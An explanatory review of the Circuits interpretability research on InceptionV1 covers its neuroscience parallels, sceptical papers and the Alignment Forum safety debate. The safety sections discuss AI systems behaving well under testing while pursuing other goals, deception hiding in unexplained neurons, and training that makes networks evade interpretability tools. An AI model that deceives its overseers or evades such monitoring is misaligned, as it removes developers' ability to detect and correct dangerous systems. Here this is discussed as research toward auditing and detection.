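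Ding and colleagues found the similarity to high-low frequency detectors in the next step, which they carried out in the digital twin. In about 77% of 1,200 randomly selected neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. They then took photographs of birds, replaced the bird and the background with different striped patterns, and found the image that each model neuron responded to most strongly. For 99.1% of neurons, that image contained an object boundary. For 77.5%, the stripes on the two sides differed in frequency, with or without a difference in orientation. Two of the four types of image had such a frequency difference, so random choice would have given about 50%.

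Ding and colleagues wrote that this property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, and suggested that biological and artificial systems may both use it to find boundaries. Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, stressed in the Bernstein Network's press release about the study, *How mice see* (2026), that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The live recordings support his statement about the images, but they don't directly confirm the preference for a difference in frequency, because nobody showed the mice the striped birds.

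The preference for fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other may also be only part of what these neurons detect. When the researchers put pieces of natural photographs into one part of the image, the frequency of the detail was only weakly correlated with the predicted response. The median correlation was −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the texture part, or about 2% and 1% of the variation. Photographs vary in many other ways, so weak correlations are not surprising, but they suggest that the neurons respond to more than frequency. In live mice, replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs cut the response to 55%, so coarse detail alone is evidently not enough for the fixed part. InceptionV1's detectors seem less selective, since the two signals they compare respond to fine or coarse patterns in almost any orientation.

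The study also doesn't show that mice build these cells the way InceptionV1 builds its detectors, so at most it supports the claim that features recur, not that circuits do. Ding and colleagues did analyse connections, using a separate dataset that combines recordings with a detailed wiring map. Across 706 connected pairs of neurons, they found that the receiving neuron tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the neuron feeding it. But they did not test whether a bipartite cell receives one group of inputs for fine texture and another for coarse, the pattern the Circuits team found.

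How strongly it supports even that claim depends on whether this was a successful prediction. Ding and colleagues described their study as exploratory and did not design it to test the 2020 suggestion. Entezari and Bair had also already predicted such cells in 2019. Sophia Sanborn, one of the mouse study's 31 authors, had advised the Circuits team on possible connections with neuroscience, and "Zoom In" thanks her for it. Her involvement is no reason to doubt the recordings, but it makes the study less of an independent discovery of the same feature.

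The exploratory design also has an advantage, because Ding and colleagues didn't build the answer into the search by starting with patterns that were fine on one side and coarse on the other. The two-part structure also appeared when they changed the design of the digital twin, and when they recorded neurons with electrodes instead of imaging. Simulated simple and complex cells put through the same procedure mostly preferred uniform stripes, so the digital twin alone is unlikely to create the preference for boundaries. Mice don't learn to see from photographs with blurred backgrounds, so if their neurons do use differences in frequency, the feature is probably useful for more than recognising what a photographer has focused on.

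The result is therefore moderate evidence that one unexpected feature of InceptionV1 has a biological counterpart, but not the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had in mind. A more direct test would show live animals the simple patterns that the Circuits team drew for its detectors, then swap the fine and coarse sides. Ding and colleagues also want to know whether their findings extend to other species, including monkeys, whose V1 differs from the mouse's in important ways. People often see the region with finer detail as the object and the coarser region as the background, which gives some reason to expect a similar mechanism in primates, but nobody has yet reported these two-part cells in them.

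## How did machine learning and computer vision researchers receive the work?

Researchers disagreed about what neurons detect before the Circuits thread began. According to Olah and colleagues, many researchers took the existence of meaningful neurons almost for granted, and much of the disagreement was never published. In the June 2020 talk, Olah said the disagreement was unsurprising because machine learning had no tradition of evaluating claims about what a neuron detects.

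Olah cited several papers for the sceptical side, three of which reported experiments on image classifiers. None of the three examined curve detectors or traced weights between neurons, so they provide only indirect evidence about the thread's claims.

### Does a network need its selective neurons?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons that respond most selectively are also the ones a network relies on. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They gave each neuron a score:

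$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the category that excites it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all other categories. The score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all categories and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. Morcos and colleagues then set each neuron to zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

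A neuron's selectivity barely predicted how much harm removing it did. In the digit network, the correlation was 0.095. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective neurons did no more harm than removing others. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, mainly because of the early layers, so removing selective neurons tended to do less harm. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective neurons, or synthesising images that excite single neurons, may be misleading.

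This result is compatible with most of what the Circuits team claimed, because the score measures selectivity for categories. A curve detector that responds twice as strongly to clocks, on average, as to everything else scores (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.33, even if "curve in this orientation" describes it very well. Early neurons that serve many categories should matter more than early neurons tied to one, which fits the negative correlation. Morcos and colleagues also said that they had not measured selectivity for features and didn't know whether their results would extend to it.

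They also found that batch normalisation, a training technique published in 2015, made neurons in the CIFAR-10 network much less selective for categories. This finding is more awkward for the thread, because the original InceptionV1 dates from 2014, before batch normalisation, and so may be easier to study one neuron at a time than later networks are. However, the Circuits team also found high-low frequency detectors as single neurons in ResNetV2-50, which does use batch normalisation.

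### Texture or shape?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested InceptionV1 under its other name, GoogLeNet. They made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks sorted these images into 16 categories. The table counts only the answers that matched the shape or the texture.

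| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

This result can be reconciled with the account of a network that assembles curves into circles and eyes into dog heads, because the experiment measured the network's final answers and the circuits claims are about what it computes along the way. InceptionV1 could detect a dog's head and still give more weight to fur when it chooses a category. It must also compute something about shape, since it chose the shape over a conflicting texture in nearly a third of these cases.

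Geirhos and colleagues also define "texture" broadly, as an image region with the same statistics throughout, so a picture filled with bottles counts as bottle texture. Detectors for curves and bottle necks would help a network recognise this texture.

The results cast more doubt on the idea that InceptionV1 relies on the arrangement of an object's parts, as the dog-head circuit suggests. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that can only see patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The correct ImageNet category was among these networks' top five predictions 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. If a classifier can reach that accuracy without seeing a whole head, the dog-head circuit might exist but contribute only modestly to InceptionV1's accuracy.

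The preference for texture depends on the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in ImageNet with the styles of randomly chosen paintings and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, it chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% after training on standard ImageNet. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticised the original test for forcing a choice between conflicting cues. Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on *local* shape. Many of the neurons in the thread's catalogue detect local shapes, such as curves, corners and eyes. If they are right, the remaining disagreement is mostly about the global arrangement of shapes.

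### Patterns that people can't see

In the third paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) criticised this kind of interpretability research directly. They studied images with tiny changes that people don't notice but that make a classifier give the wrong answer. They argued that the changes work because photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the category.

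Their definition of a feature is almost the same as the thread's: a function $f$ that assigns a number to each image. If $y$ is +1 for one category and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when the first inequality below holds, and robustly useful when the second one holds too:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

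The minimum is over all permitted small changes $\delta$ to the image. A feature can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose $f$ is a weighted sum of the brightness of 10,000 pixels, where each weight is 0.025 or −0.025, and the average of $y f(x)$ is 0.5. Changing every pixel by 0.004, about one step on the usual 256-level scale, can lower $y f(x)$ by 10,000 × 0.025 × 0.004 = 1. The average then falls to −0.5, so the feature points to the wrong category.

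To show that networks can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong category, then labelled the image with that category. To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with incorrect labels. The researchers trained new networks on this set and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

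| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong category fixed by the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible dog features will call ordinary dogs cats and score badly. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the networks must have learned patterns that people can't see.

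In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019), who later co-wrote *Zoom In*, suspected that the altered images also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. In the version with random labels, these could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. This correction leaves most of the effect unexplained and doesn't account for the last row, where ordinary features point the wrong way. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed altered images that fool one network without fooling others and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore only quirks of one classifier, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still treats the two kinds separately.

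Ilyas and colleagues argued that interpretability methods which favour natural-looking explanations hide features that matter to the network, and they cited *Feature Visualization* as an example. The criticism has merit, because the method in that paper suppresses fine noise, and the neuron may respond to some of that noise. Other evidence still shows that curves excite the curve detectors, but a neuron can detect curves and also be sensitive to patterns people can't see.

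*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests how both accounts could be right. It hypothesizes that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

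Of the three sceptical papers, this one conflicts most with the thread, because it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people can understand all of a network's features. In the body of *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made the weaker claim that the *typical* neuron or direction is understandable. They also thought many of the sceptical papers were more nuanced than their reputation, and they often met people who believed that neural networks understand nothing beyond texture.

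### Talks, a newsletter and a Slack channel

Before the argument appeared in print, Olah presented it in a keynote at VISxAI 2019, a workshop on using visualisation to explain AI, and informally at MILA and the Vector Institute, two Canadian machine learning research centres. "Zoom In" thanks several prominent researchers for comments or support, including Christian Szegedy, first author of the InceptionV1 paper, and Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune, who had helped measure how far retrained networks agree. These researchers engaged with the work but did not necessarily accept its claims.

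In the June 2020 talk, part of a tutorial at the major computer vision conference CVPR, Olah challenged the audience to "fully understand" a single network. Olah argued that showing this to be possible, even with immense effort, would profoundly change how people talk about neural networks. Nobody met the challenge while the thread was running. In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah estimated that about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons had been reverse engineered, the same share as in the talk, but still called it by far the closest thing to a fully reverse-engineered model.

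The newsletter Dynamically Typed called "Zoom In" fascinating and judged that it had substantive evidence for its claims about features and circuits. The newsletter covered the thread again in 2021 in *Three times Distill*. Its coverage mostly summarised the articles.

At the time of the talk, the Slack channel had over 300 members, but only about 20 were active. About ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects, and several drafts were unpublished. Membership passed 600 by January 2021, which shows growing interest but not how many people were doing research.

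The channel gave the team readers and feedback, but the OpenAI group and a few collaborators did most of the published research. "Zoom In" thanks Stefan Sietzen, a channel member, for detailed feedback and looks forward to his work in future articles, but he is not among the nine authors Distill credits for the thread.

### What review did the articles have?

Under Distill's publication policy, an editor chose outside reviewers to assess a normal article's communication and scientific integrity, and the journal published the reviews on GitHub if it accepted the article. The policy also let the journal publish invited content without peer review.

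The Circuits articles appear to have followed this second route. The thread's home page describes them as early-stage exploratory research and leaves decisions about new articles to the thread's previous authors, with an uninvolved editor stepping in only if they disagree. This made it easier to publish quickly, but people already committed to the approach decided what to include.

Olah was also one of Distill's editors. For ordinary submissions, the journal barred editors from handling their own papers and appointed an independent "acting editor". Such conflicts were common, and Distill (2018) explained in an editorial that social ties in a small field often made outside editors necessary. Olah and Cammarata helped draft the July 2021 editorial announcing the journal's hiatus. In it, Distill acknowledged that critics saw articles by editors as a kind of corruption, but defended them as valuable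 experiments in publishing. It also questioned how well peer review catches errors and argued that informal comments from colleagues are often faster and more useful.

The promised commentary from experts in neighbouring fields, which could have made up for the lighter review, never appeared. All nine items on the home page are the thread's own articles. The journal had published such a debate before, in August 2019, about the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, with separate comments by Goh, Nakkiran and others and replies from the original authors. Ilyas and colleagues thanked Olah and Goh, among others, for helping to replicate and extend their experiments. A similar exchange about curve detectors could have produced the independent labelling that the evidence lacked.

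Readers may have checked the work even though no commentary was published. Several articles came with notebooks that let them reproduce the results. But readers of the thread can't see which objections experts raised in private, or how the team answered them.

### Citations and later responses

Citation totals give little indication of how widely researchers used the thread. Rankless' *Nick Cammarata*, a profile based on the OpenAlex database, lists 614 citations to ten papers. Rankless' *Chris Olah*, which covers a longer career and runs to 2026, lists about 2,100 citations to 20 papers. Both totals include work outside the thread. For example, one of Olah's most-cited papers is a 2016 article about checkerboard patterns in generated images.

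In later work, Gorton, Dravid and colleagues, and Oikarinen and Weng all took claims like those in the Circuits thread seriously enough to test them, and some of those claims needed correction.

Some of the sceptics responded with experiments too. Geirhos and two of his co-authors on the texture paper, Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel, took part in a study of whether feature visualizations help people predict a neuron's responses. They objected to the quality of the evidence rather than to the study of neurons itself.

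### The vocabulary and the method

The thread's vocabulary spread further than its method. In slides for BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, Wiegreffe (2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah's team and its March 2020 article, "Zoom In". This attribution is slightly imprecise, because the article mentions the "mechanistic implementations" of neurons but doesn't use the full term. Still, the attribution shows that language researchers saw a project on vision models as the start of a field they now shared.

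Mechanistic interpretability was a small field for several years. According to an estimate in an April 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, it had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Anthropic's interpretability team, which included Olah and Carter, had 17 people.

Few later vision studies followed the Circuits team's method of identifying neurons by eye and then reading the weights between them. Some compared activations without tracing circuits, and others traced circuits only after replacing individual neurons with learned features. Computer vision groups also tried to automate the search for circuits, because few had months to study ten neurons by hand.

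## How did the work shape the safety case for interpretability in 2020 and 2021?

An AI system may behave well in tests while pursuing some other goal, for example because it can tell when people are testing it. Its behaviour would then give no warning, but its internal computation might, if somebody could interpret it. This is why AI safety researchers took an interest in the Circuits thread, which studied how vision models detect things like curves and dog heads. The thread explained parts of a trained network in unusual detail, and the researchers used it as evidence about what might be possible with far more capable systems.

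The safety arguments for interpretability are older than the thread. Four months before "Zoom In", the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019) described how Olah expected interpretability to help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. His post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Olah called the account pretty accurate but credited many of the ideas to colleagues.

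### Four ways that understanding might help

Olah put auditing first, meaning that developers would examine what a system had learned before releasing it. If they found something dangerous, they would discard the system and train another. Olah called this a mulligan, after the free second shot in a friendly game of golf.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 trained systems would be dangerous and that an audit exposes 15 of them. Of the 85 that pass, 5 are dangerous, so the risk falls from 20% to about 6%. Even an audit that misses a quarter of the dangerous systems is therefore useful, provided that developers discard the ones that fail.

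Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance so that it classifies any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then has to work out what changed using interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post after the first Circuits articles had appeared, wanted to know how often the auditors had succeeded. Without that figure, the game is a good idea for a test but does not yet show that the tools work.

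Auditing requires tools that find problems nobody thought to look for. High-low frequency detectors are encouraging because the team found them without expecting them. But an auditor also needs confidence that the explanation leaves out nothing important, and most of InceptionV1's neurons had no explanation. Hubinger added that the system must not be actively deceiving the tools. InceptionV1 only classifies photographs, so it provides no evidence about such deception.

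Olah also hoped for "deliberate design", in which engineers use their understanding of why a system works to improve it, instead of trying many changes and keeping those that raise the score. People who have seen a proper structural analysis of a bridge notice when one is missing, while someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one.

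For this to work, understanding a network has to show engineers how to improve it. Olah gave a discouraging example in the comments. InceptionV1 has a cluster of neurons for three-dimensional curvature, which suggests that adding neurons there might help. While the team was working this out, somebody else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

If deliberate design succeeded, it would probably also speed up the development of powerful AI. Olah was willing to accept this because the faster methods would also be better understood. A commenter called Raemon worried that people might understand enough to build capable systems but not enough to make them safe. The vision work could hardly settle the question, since it had produced few practical gains of any kind. Olah's best example of a practical gain was the earlier article about checkerboard patterns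 in generated images.

Another proposal was to give a network feedback on its process as well as its answers, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Developers would add a penalty during training whenever interpretability tools revealed a bad way of reaching an answer. This works only if the tools stay accurate while the network is being trained to avoid the penalty. The Circuits team studied a finished network that had not been trained this way, so its results don't show whether the tools would stay accurate.

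The last proposal was to build "microscopes", a term that Cammarata coined. Most plans for advanced AI involve agents, which take actions in the world. A microscope would instead be a network that learns to predict data. People would then study its insides and use what they learn to make their own decisions. Hubinger explains the difference with Google Translate. People can use it to translate a sentence, or they could try to extract all the linguistic knowledge it contains.

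Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents and was mostly betting on the other three proposals. A microscope also has to contain knowledge that people lack and can absorb. Olah had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart, a small example of the idea working. Filan pointed to Go as a less encouraging case. Players had learned a lot from the moves and win probabilities of strong programs, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had found by looking inside one. Another commenter, Ofer, noted that the process of training the microscope also needs to be safe.

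### A forecast based on a few networks

All four proposals need interpretability to keep working as AI becomes more capable. Olah expected models to become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again as their capacity grew. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer, until at around human level they start to become alien to people.

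The evidence for this from vision models was that stronger image classifiers seemed to have clearer concepts. For example, Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet. That fits the middle of the forecast, but both networks are far below the general human level at which the trend is supposed to reverse, and they differ in design as well as strength.

Filan also objected that even if a system uses concepts that people would understand, researchers may be unable to recover them from its neurons. Neuroscientists, for example, can't recover the details of a person's concepts from the wiring of the brain, even though other people understand those concepts easily. The curve circuit partly answers this objection, because the team did connect a familiar concept to individual weights. However, Filan did not expect the thread's method of inspecting neurons and weights by hand to scale.

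### What the Alignment Forum made of "Zoom In"

When Olah and colleagues published "Zoom In", Hubinger linked to it on the Alignment Forum and praised it for making specific claims that other researchers could test and build on. In the short discussion that followed, commenters raised most of the objections that later mattered.

One participant asked whether Conway's Game of Life is interpretable. In this simulation, each cell on a grid switches on or off according to a simple rule about its eight neighbours. Anyone can predict a single cell's next state, but there is no obvious way to predict what a random starting pattern will look like a million steps later without running the simulation. This raises a difficulty for the Circuits approach, in which researchers hope to build statements about a whole network from statements about small pieces.

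In reply, another participant argued that the real world contains large, repeated structures such as trees and cars, and that a network trained on it should reflect them. Others noted that even the Game of Life has many stable patterns, and that a program called Hashlife uses such regularities to run it much faster. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, has no such shortcuts because its designers deliberately excluded them.

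This is a good reason to expect *some* structure in trained networks, such as the line-to-curve circuit. It doesn't guarantee that the structure extends all the way to the network's final behaviour. The team's dog-head circuit reaches into deeper layers but remained largely untested.

### The doubt about residual networks

Another participant, who had not yet read the article, thought that the success of residual networks was evidence against its claims. Each block of a residual network adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. If $x_l$ is the list of activations entering block $l$ and $F_l$ is what the block computes, then

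$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l), \qquad x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(x_l)$$

(The second formula leaves out the occasional blocks that change the layer's size.) With many blocks, each one may change the activations only slightly. The participant thought this looked more like a continuous "massaging" of the data than a decision tree a person could follow.

The team found high-low frequency detectors in ResNetV2-50, a residual network. This partly resolves the doubt, since at least one early feature takes a recognisable form there. But because of the sum in the formula, a feature late in the network can receive contributions from every earlier block, so a diagram of the weights between two neighbouring blocks may show only a small part of how the network computes it.

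### Could the important part be in the missing 5%?

The objection most specific to safety was that researchers might become very good at explaining 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% contained the dangerous part. The participant who raised it was thinking of deception and of "mesa-optimisation", in which a trained network itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, possibly not the one its developers intended.

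Explaining a high percentage of a model's neurons is not reassuring by itself, because a small group of neurons can have a large effect. *Curve Circuits* reported that switching off the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, about 0.1% of InceptionV1's neurons, reduced the model's accuracy by 3.3%, a result that an AI safety researcher cited in 2021. An unexplained 5% would be about 500 neurons, enough for fifty groups of that size. The explained share of InceptionV1 was far below 95%.

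Participants gave several replies:

- Researchers could rebuild the 95% they understand as a separate program and leave out the rest. Every part of that program would be transparent, and the loss in performance would show how much the missing 5% had mattered.
- Once researchers know what makes circuits understandable, they might train networks to have more of them and raise the share from 95% to 99.9%.
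- Something as large as deception would probably not end up in the unexplained part by chance. The network would have to be hiding it. Developers could therefore use their partial understanding early in training to steer the network away from deception before it was able to hide anything.

The first reply is the most practical because it leads to an experiment, though its proponent acknowledged that a transparent program can still be unsafe. The third is more ambitious because it would turn an incomplete explanation into something like a guarantee. Its proponent suggested doing this by enforcing a simple condition that rules out deception, such as "myopia", where a system ignores the later consequences of its outputs.

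The objector wasn't convinced that hiding requires intent. The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that networks use patterns people can't see, even though nothing tried to conceal them. The remaining dispute was whether something as large as deception could also be obscure by default. The objector thought a network could carry out an important procedure in a form that is simply hard to untangle. InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons support this view, because they make the network hard to interpret although its training didn't reward obscurity.

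### Training a network against the tools

Supporters of interpretability pointed out another problem with the third reply. If developers penalise a network whenever their tools detect something bad, training can remove it or change it into a form the tools miss. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an earlier Distill article that Hubinger quotes, Olah and coauthors had warned that such training may "lead to the model fooling us" if developers aren't careful.

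In the example with 100 systems, an audit exposed 15 of the 20 dangerous ones. Suppose the developers use the same audit as a training penalty, and training makes those 15 undetectable instead of safe. All 100 systems then pass, including the 20 dangerous ones, so the risk is back to 20% and the developers no longer have a warning.

In the "Zoom In" discussion, the proponent of early steering conceded that training might overfit to the tools in this way. The reply was that such accidental evasion should be much easier to deal with than a system that hides things on purpose. That seems plausible, but no experiment in the Circuits work had tested it. A simple first test would have been to train an image classifier with a penalty on some visible feature, such as curve detectors, then check whether the network still detected curves through combinations of neurons. Gorton later found curve features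 that no single neuron represents, which suggests that a network could evade the penalty this way.

### Newsletter, interview and funding call

In 2020 the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, summarised the thread's three claims. In 2021 Rohin Shah, who wrote most of the newsletter and worked at DeepMind, discussed the thread again at length. He was impressed by how carefully the team kept adding kinds of evidence after the first three had persuaded him. He considered the hand-written curve detectors a powerful validation that at least their author understood the circuit.

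Shah noted that the curve circuit's 50,000 parameters are far fewer than the billions in a language model. He also asked whether equivariance is common in networks trained on realistic tasks or special to vision. The answer matters because equivariance reduced the work on curves by a factor of about 50, leaving the equivalent of roughly 1,000 separate parameters to understand. A language model with 100 billion parameters is 2 million times the size of the curve circuit, but if it has no comparable repetition, there is 100 million times as much to understand.

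The same issue covered a study by Goh and others of CLIP, OpenAI's network that learns from images and captions. CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no sign that CLIP combines "California" with "city". This matters for auditing because it shows that a careful search of a network's neurons can miss an ability the network has.

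Olah, who had by then left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, went further in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). He cited the hand-written weights, the recurrence of features across networks, and new results from CLIP. He also said that different networks learn "literally" the same weights between the same neurons, a stronger claim than the thread's comparisons support.

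On safety, Olah was more careful and described several degrees of success:

- Researchers understand everything in a powerful system and can be confident that it isn't lying or manipulating anyone.
- They understand only one part, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it is being manipulative.
- They catch some problems with some probability and get a second try.
- They can't rely on catching problems in the final system, but their findings in earlier ones help society judge how common such problems are.

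Even the least ambitious of these went beyond the evidence from InceptionV1, which had not revealed a safety problem. Olah hoped interpretability could scale to larger models because they would be easier to understand in some ways, more repeated patterns like equivariance would turn up, and people would put in a great deal of work if the stakes were high enough. Researchers might also find larger structures, such as specialised branches, and use them to identify which parts of a network matter for safety.

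In October 2021 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which offered researchers up to $1 million over as much as two years. Olah wrote the part called *Interpretability*, which asked for work on reverse engineering neural networks. He argued that testing can find the problems people anticipate, but software engineers deal with unexpected ones by reading code, and nobody could yet do that with a neural network.

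Olah's main evidence was the Circuits thread. He described three ways someone could show that they fully understand a network: explain each neuron in terms of the layer before it, explain every parameter, or rewrite the network by hand from the theory. He wrote that all three had "roughly been achieved for curve circuits". That claim is generous, given the many small weights that Voss and colleagues couldn't explain.

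His evidence that inspection can reveal unexpected problems came from CLIP. The study found neurons related to many topics, including race, religion, mental health and pregnancy, while research on bias had mostly looked at a couple of categories such as race and gender. It also traced some worrying connections, such as a neuron for Asian culture that made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. This is much closer to a real audit than any of the work on InceptionV1. Still, CLIP had learned these associations from its data and wasn't hiding them.

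### The curve circuit as a replacement part

A few days later, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, responded in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP* (2021). He was much more optimistic about this kind of research than he had been four years earlier and credited Olah for championing it. He thought the most exciting result in the thread was the preliminary experiment in which the team put its hand-written curve detectors into InceptionV1. The detectors recovered about half of the accuracy that the network loses without its natural curve detectors.

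Half is less than the "(mostly)" in Nanda's later description of the result. It also falls short of the standard Goh set in 2019, when Wei Dai asked in a comment on Hubinger's post what it means for an explanation to be faithful to a network. Goh answered that the interpretable version should work as a drop-in replacement "with no impact on final accuracy".

Christiano also thought the result might be noise, because the sample was small. He added that setting neurons to zero can disrupt a network badly, perhaps more than retraining it without them would, so even a crude imitation of their usual activity might recover half of the loss. One could check this by replacing each detector's output with its average, or with its output for a different photograph. If that also recovered half, the experiment would be weak evidence that the team understood curves.

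Christiano thought the team could get much better results with more work, for instance by adding colour. He was less worried than Shah about size because he thought people might eventually automate the steps a human researcher takes. In his view, the immediate obstacle was that researchers had almost no examples of really understanding anything, even on a small scale.

### From curves to deception

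Both supporters and doubters knew that a curve detector in an image classifier is very different from deception in a capable agent. In the 2019 discussion, Olah said the usual reply to his work was that models with some further property, such as language, planning, very large size, or learning by trial and error, would be different. He considered these concerns reasonable, but countered that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models. That record is a reason to distrust confident predictions of failure, but we can't tell from it which of these properties will cause trouble.

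The team could test a curve detector by drawing a stimulus and checking the neuron's response, but to test a detector for deception, researchers first need a definition of deception. In his call for proposals, Olah treated finding one as part of the challenge and suggested two. In the weaker version, a model produces a statement that it internally represents as false. In the stronger one, it also represents another participant in the conversation whom it aims to persuade of the falsehood. To test a detector for either, researchers would need models they already know to be deceptive, perhaps ones they had deliberately trained that way, as in the auditing game.

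It is also easy to misjudge what a model represents. When researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod. Shah warned against concluding that CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod, since it might represent both the apple and the label but have no way to express both in a single category. Judging whether a system is deceptive requires comparing what it represents with what it outputs, so this kind of mistake would matter a great deal.

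Ben Pace, another commenter on Hubinger's post, doubted that understanding a system would be enough to make it secure. Even if researchers could turn a network into readable code the size of the Linux kernel, as Olah hoped, Pace thought the code would be very hard to secure because nobody had designed it with security in mind.

Christiano still expected interpretability to give earlier warning of deliberate harm. He thought that hiding its reasoning might be extremely hard for a model that nobody had trained against the tools, and that careful researchers would probably notice any hiding as it began. But he also suspected that curve detectors are among the easiest circuits and that many neurons in powerful systems would have no simple description, much like a single transistor in a computer. He recommended that a newcomer to the field finish the work on curve detectors before trying another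 neuron of similar complexity.

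## Were the examples cherry-picked, and is the evidence sound?

Seven months after *Zoom In* appeared, two researchers at Facebook warned that people who study neural networks trust pictures too easily. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, counted the essay among works that make claims about neurons purely from visualizations or other qualitative properties. That isn't quite fair, because three of the seven arguments about curve detectors come from the weights. But they and other critics raised three charges that deserve separate answers:

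- The published neurons may be unusually clear ones. Leavitt and Morcos warned of cherry-picking, "intentionally or unintentionally", and the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte had voiced a similar worry about visualizations in 2015.
- The images that excite a neuron most may give a false picture of what it usually does. A group at the University of Tübingen, including Judy Borowski and Roland Zimmermann, tested this in several experiments.
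- The explanations may never have been at risk of failing. This was Leavitt and Morcos's main complaint about interpretability research in general.

Skeptics had in mind the precedent of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. Many people found these maps convincing. In 2018 researchers replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, and several methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and they looked right because edges outline objects regardless of what the network was doing.

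### Choosing the neurons

The Circuits team chose favourable cases, including curves themselves and the four detectors in its clearest circuit diagram, and it said so. The hand-labelling covered only one of the ten detectors, 3b:379. These limits don't make the findings about those neurons false, but they become a problem when somebody uses the findings to describe the rest of the network.

The simplest protection against cherry-picking is to publish everything. The catalogue of the first five layers comes close, because it includes the neurons that the team couldn't explain. The thread has no similar catalogue for the later layers, only a few examples such as dog heads and cars.

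In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared nine hand-picked neurons in InceptionV1 with 36 random ones. Most of the hand-picked neurons came from a gallery of clear examples in the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*. The researchers showed ten people images that excite a neuron, then asked which of two new photographs also excites it. People did slightly better on the hand-picked neurons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

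The experiment used nine hand-picked neurons and ten participants, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. The result is still evidence against the suspicion that only a few selected neurons have recognisable pictures. It doesn't show that people can explain a random neuron, because someone can match two images by colour or texture without knowing what the neuron detects. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph, and couldn't tell how they had done it.

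### What people can predict from the pictures

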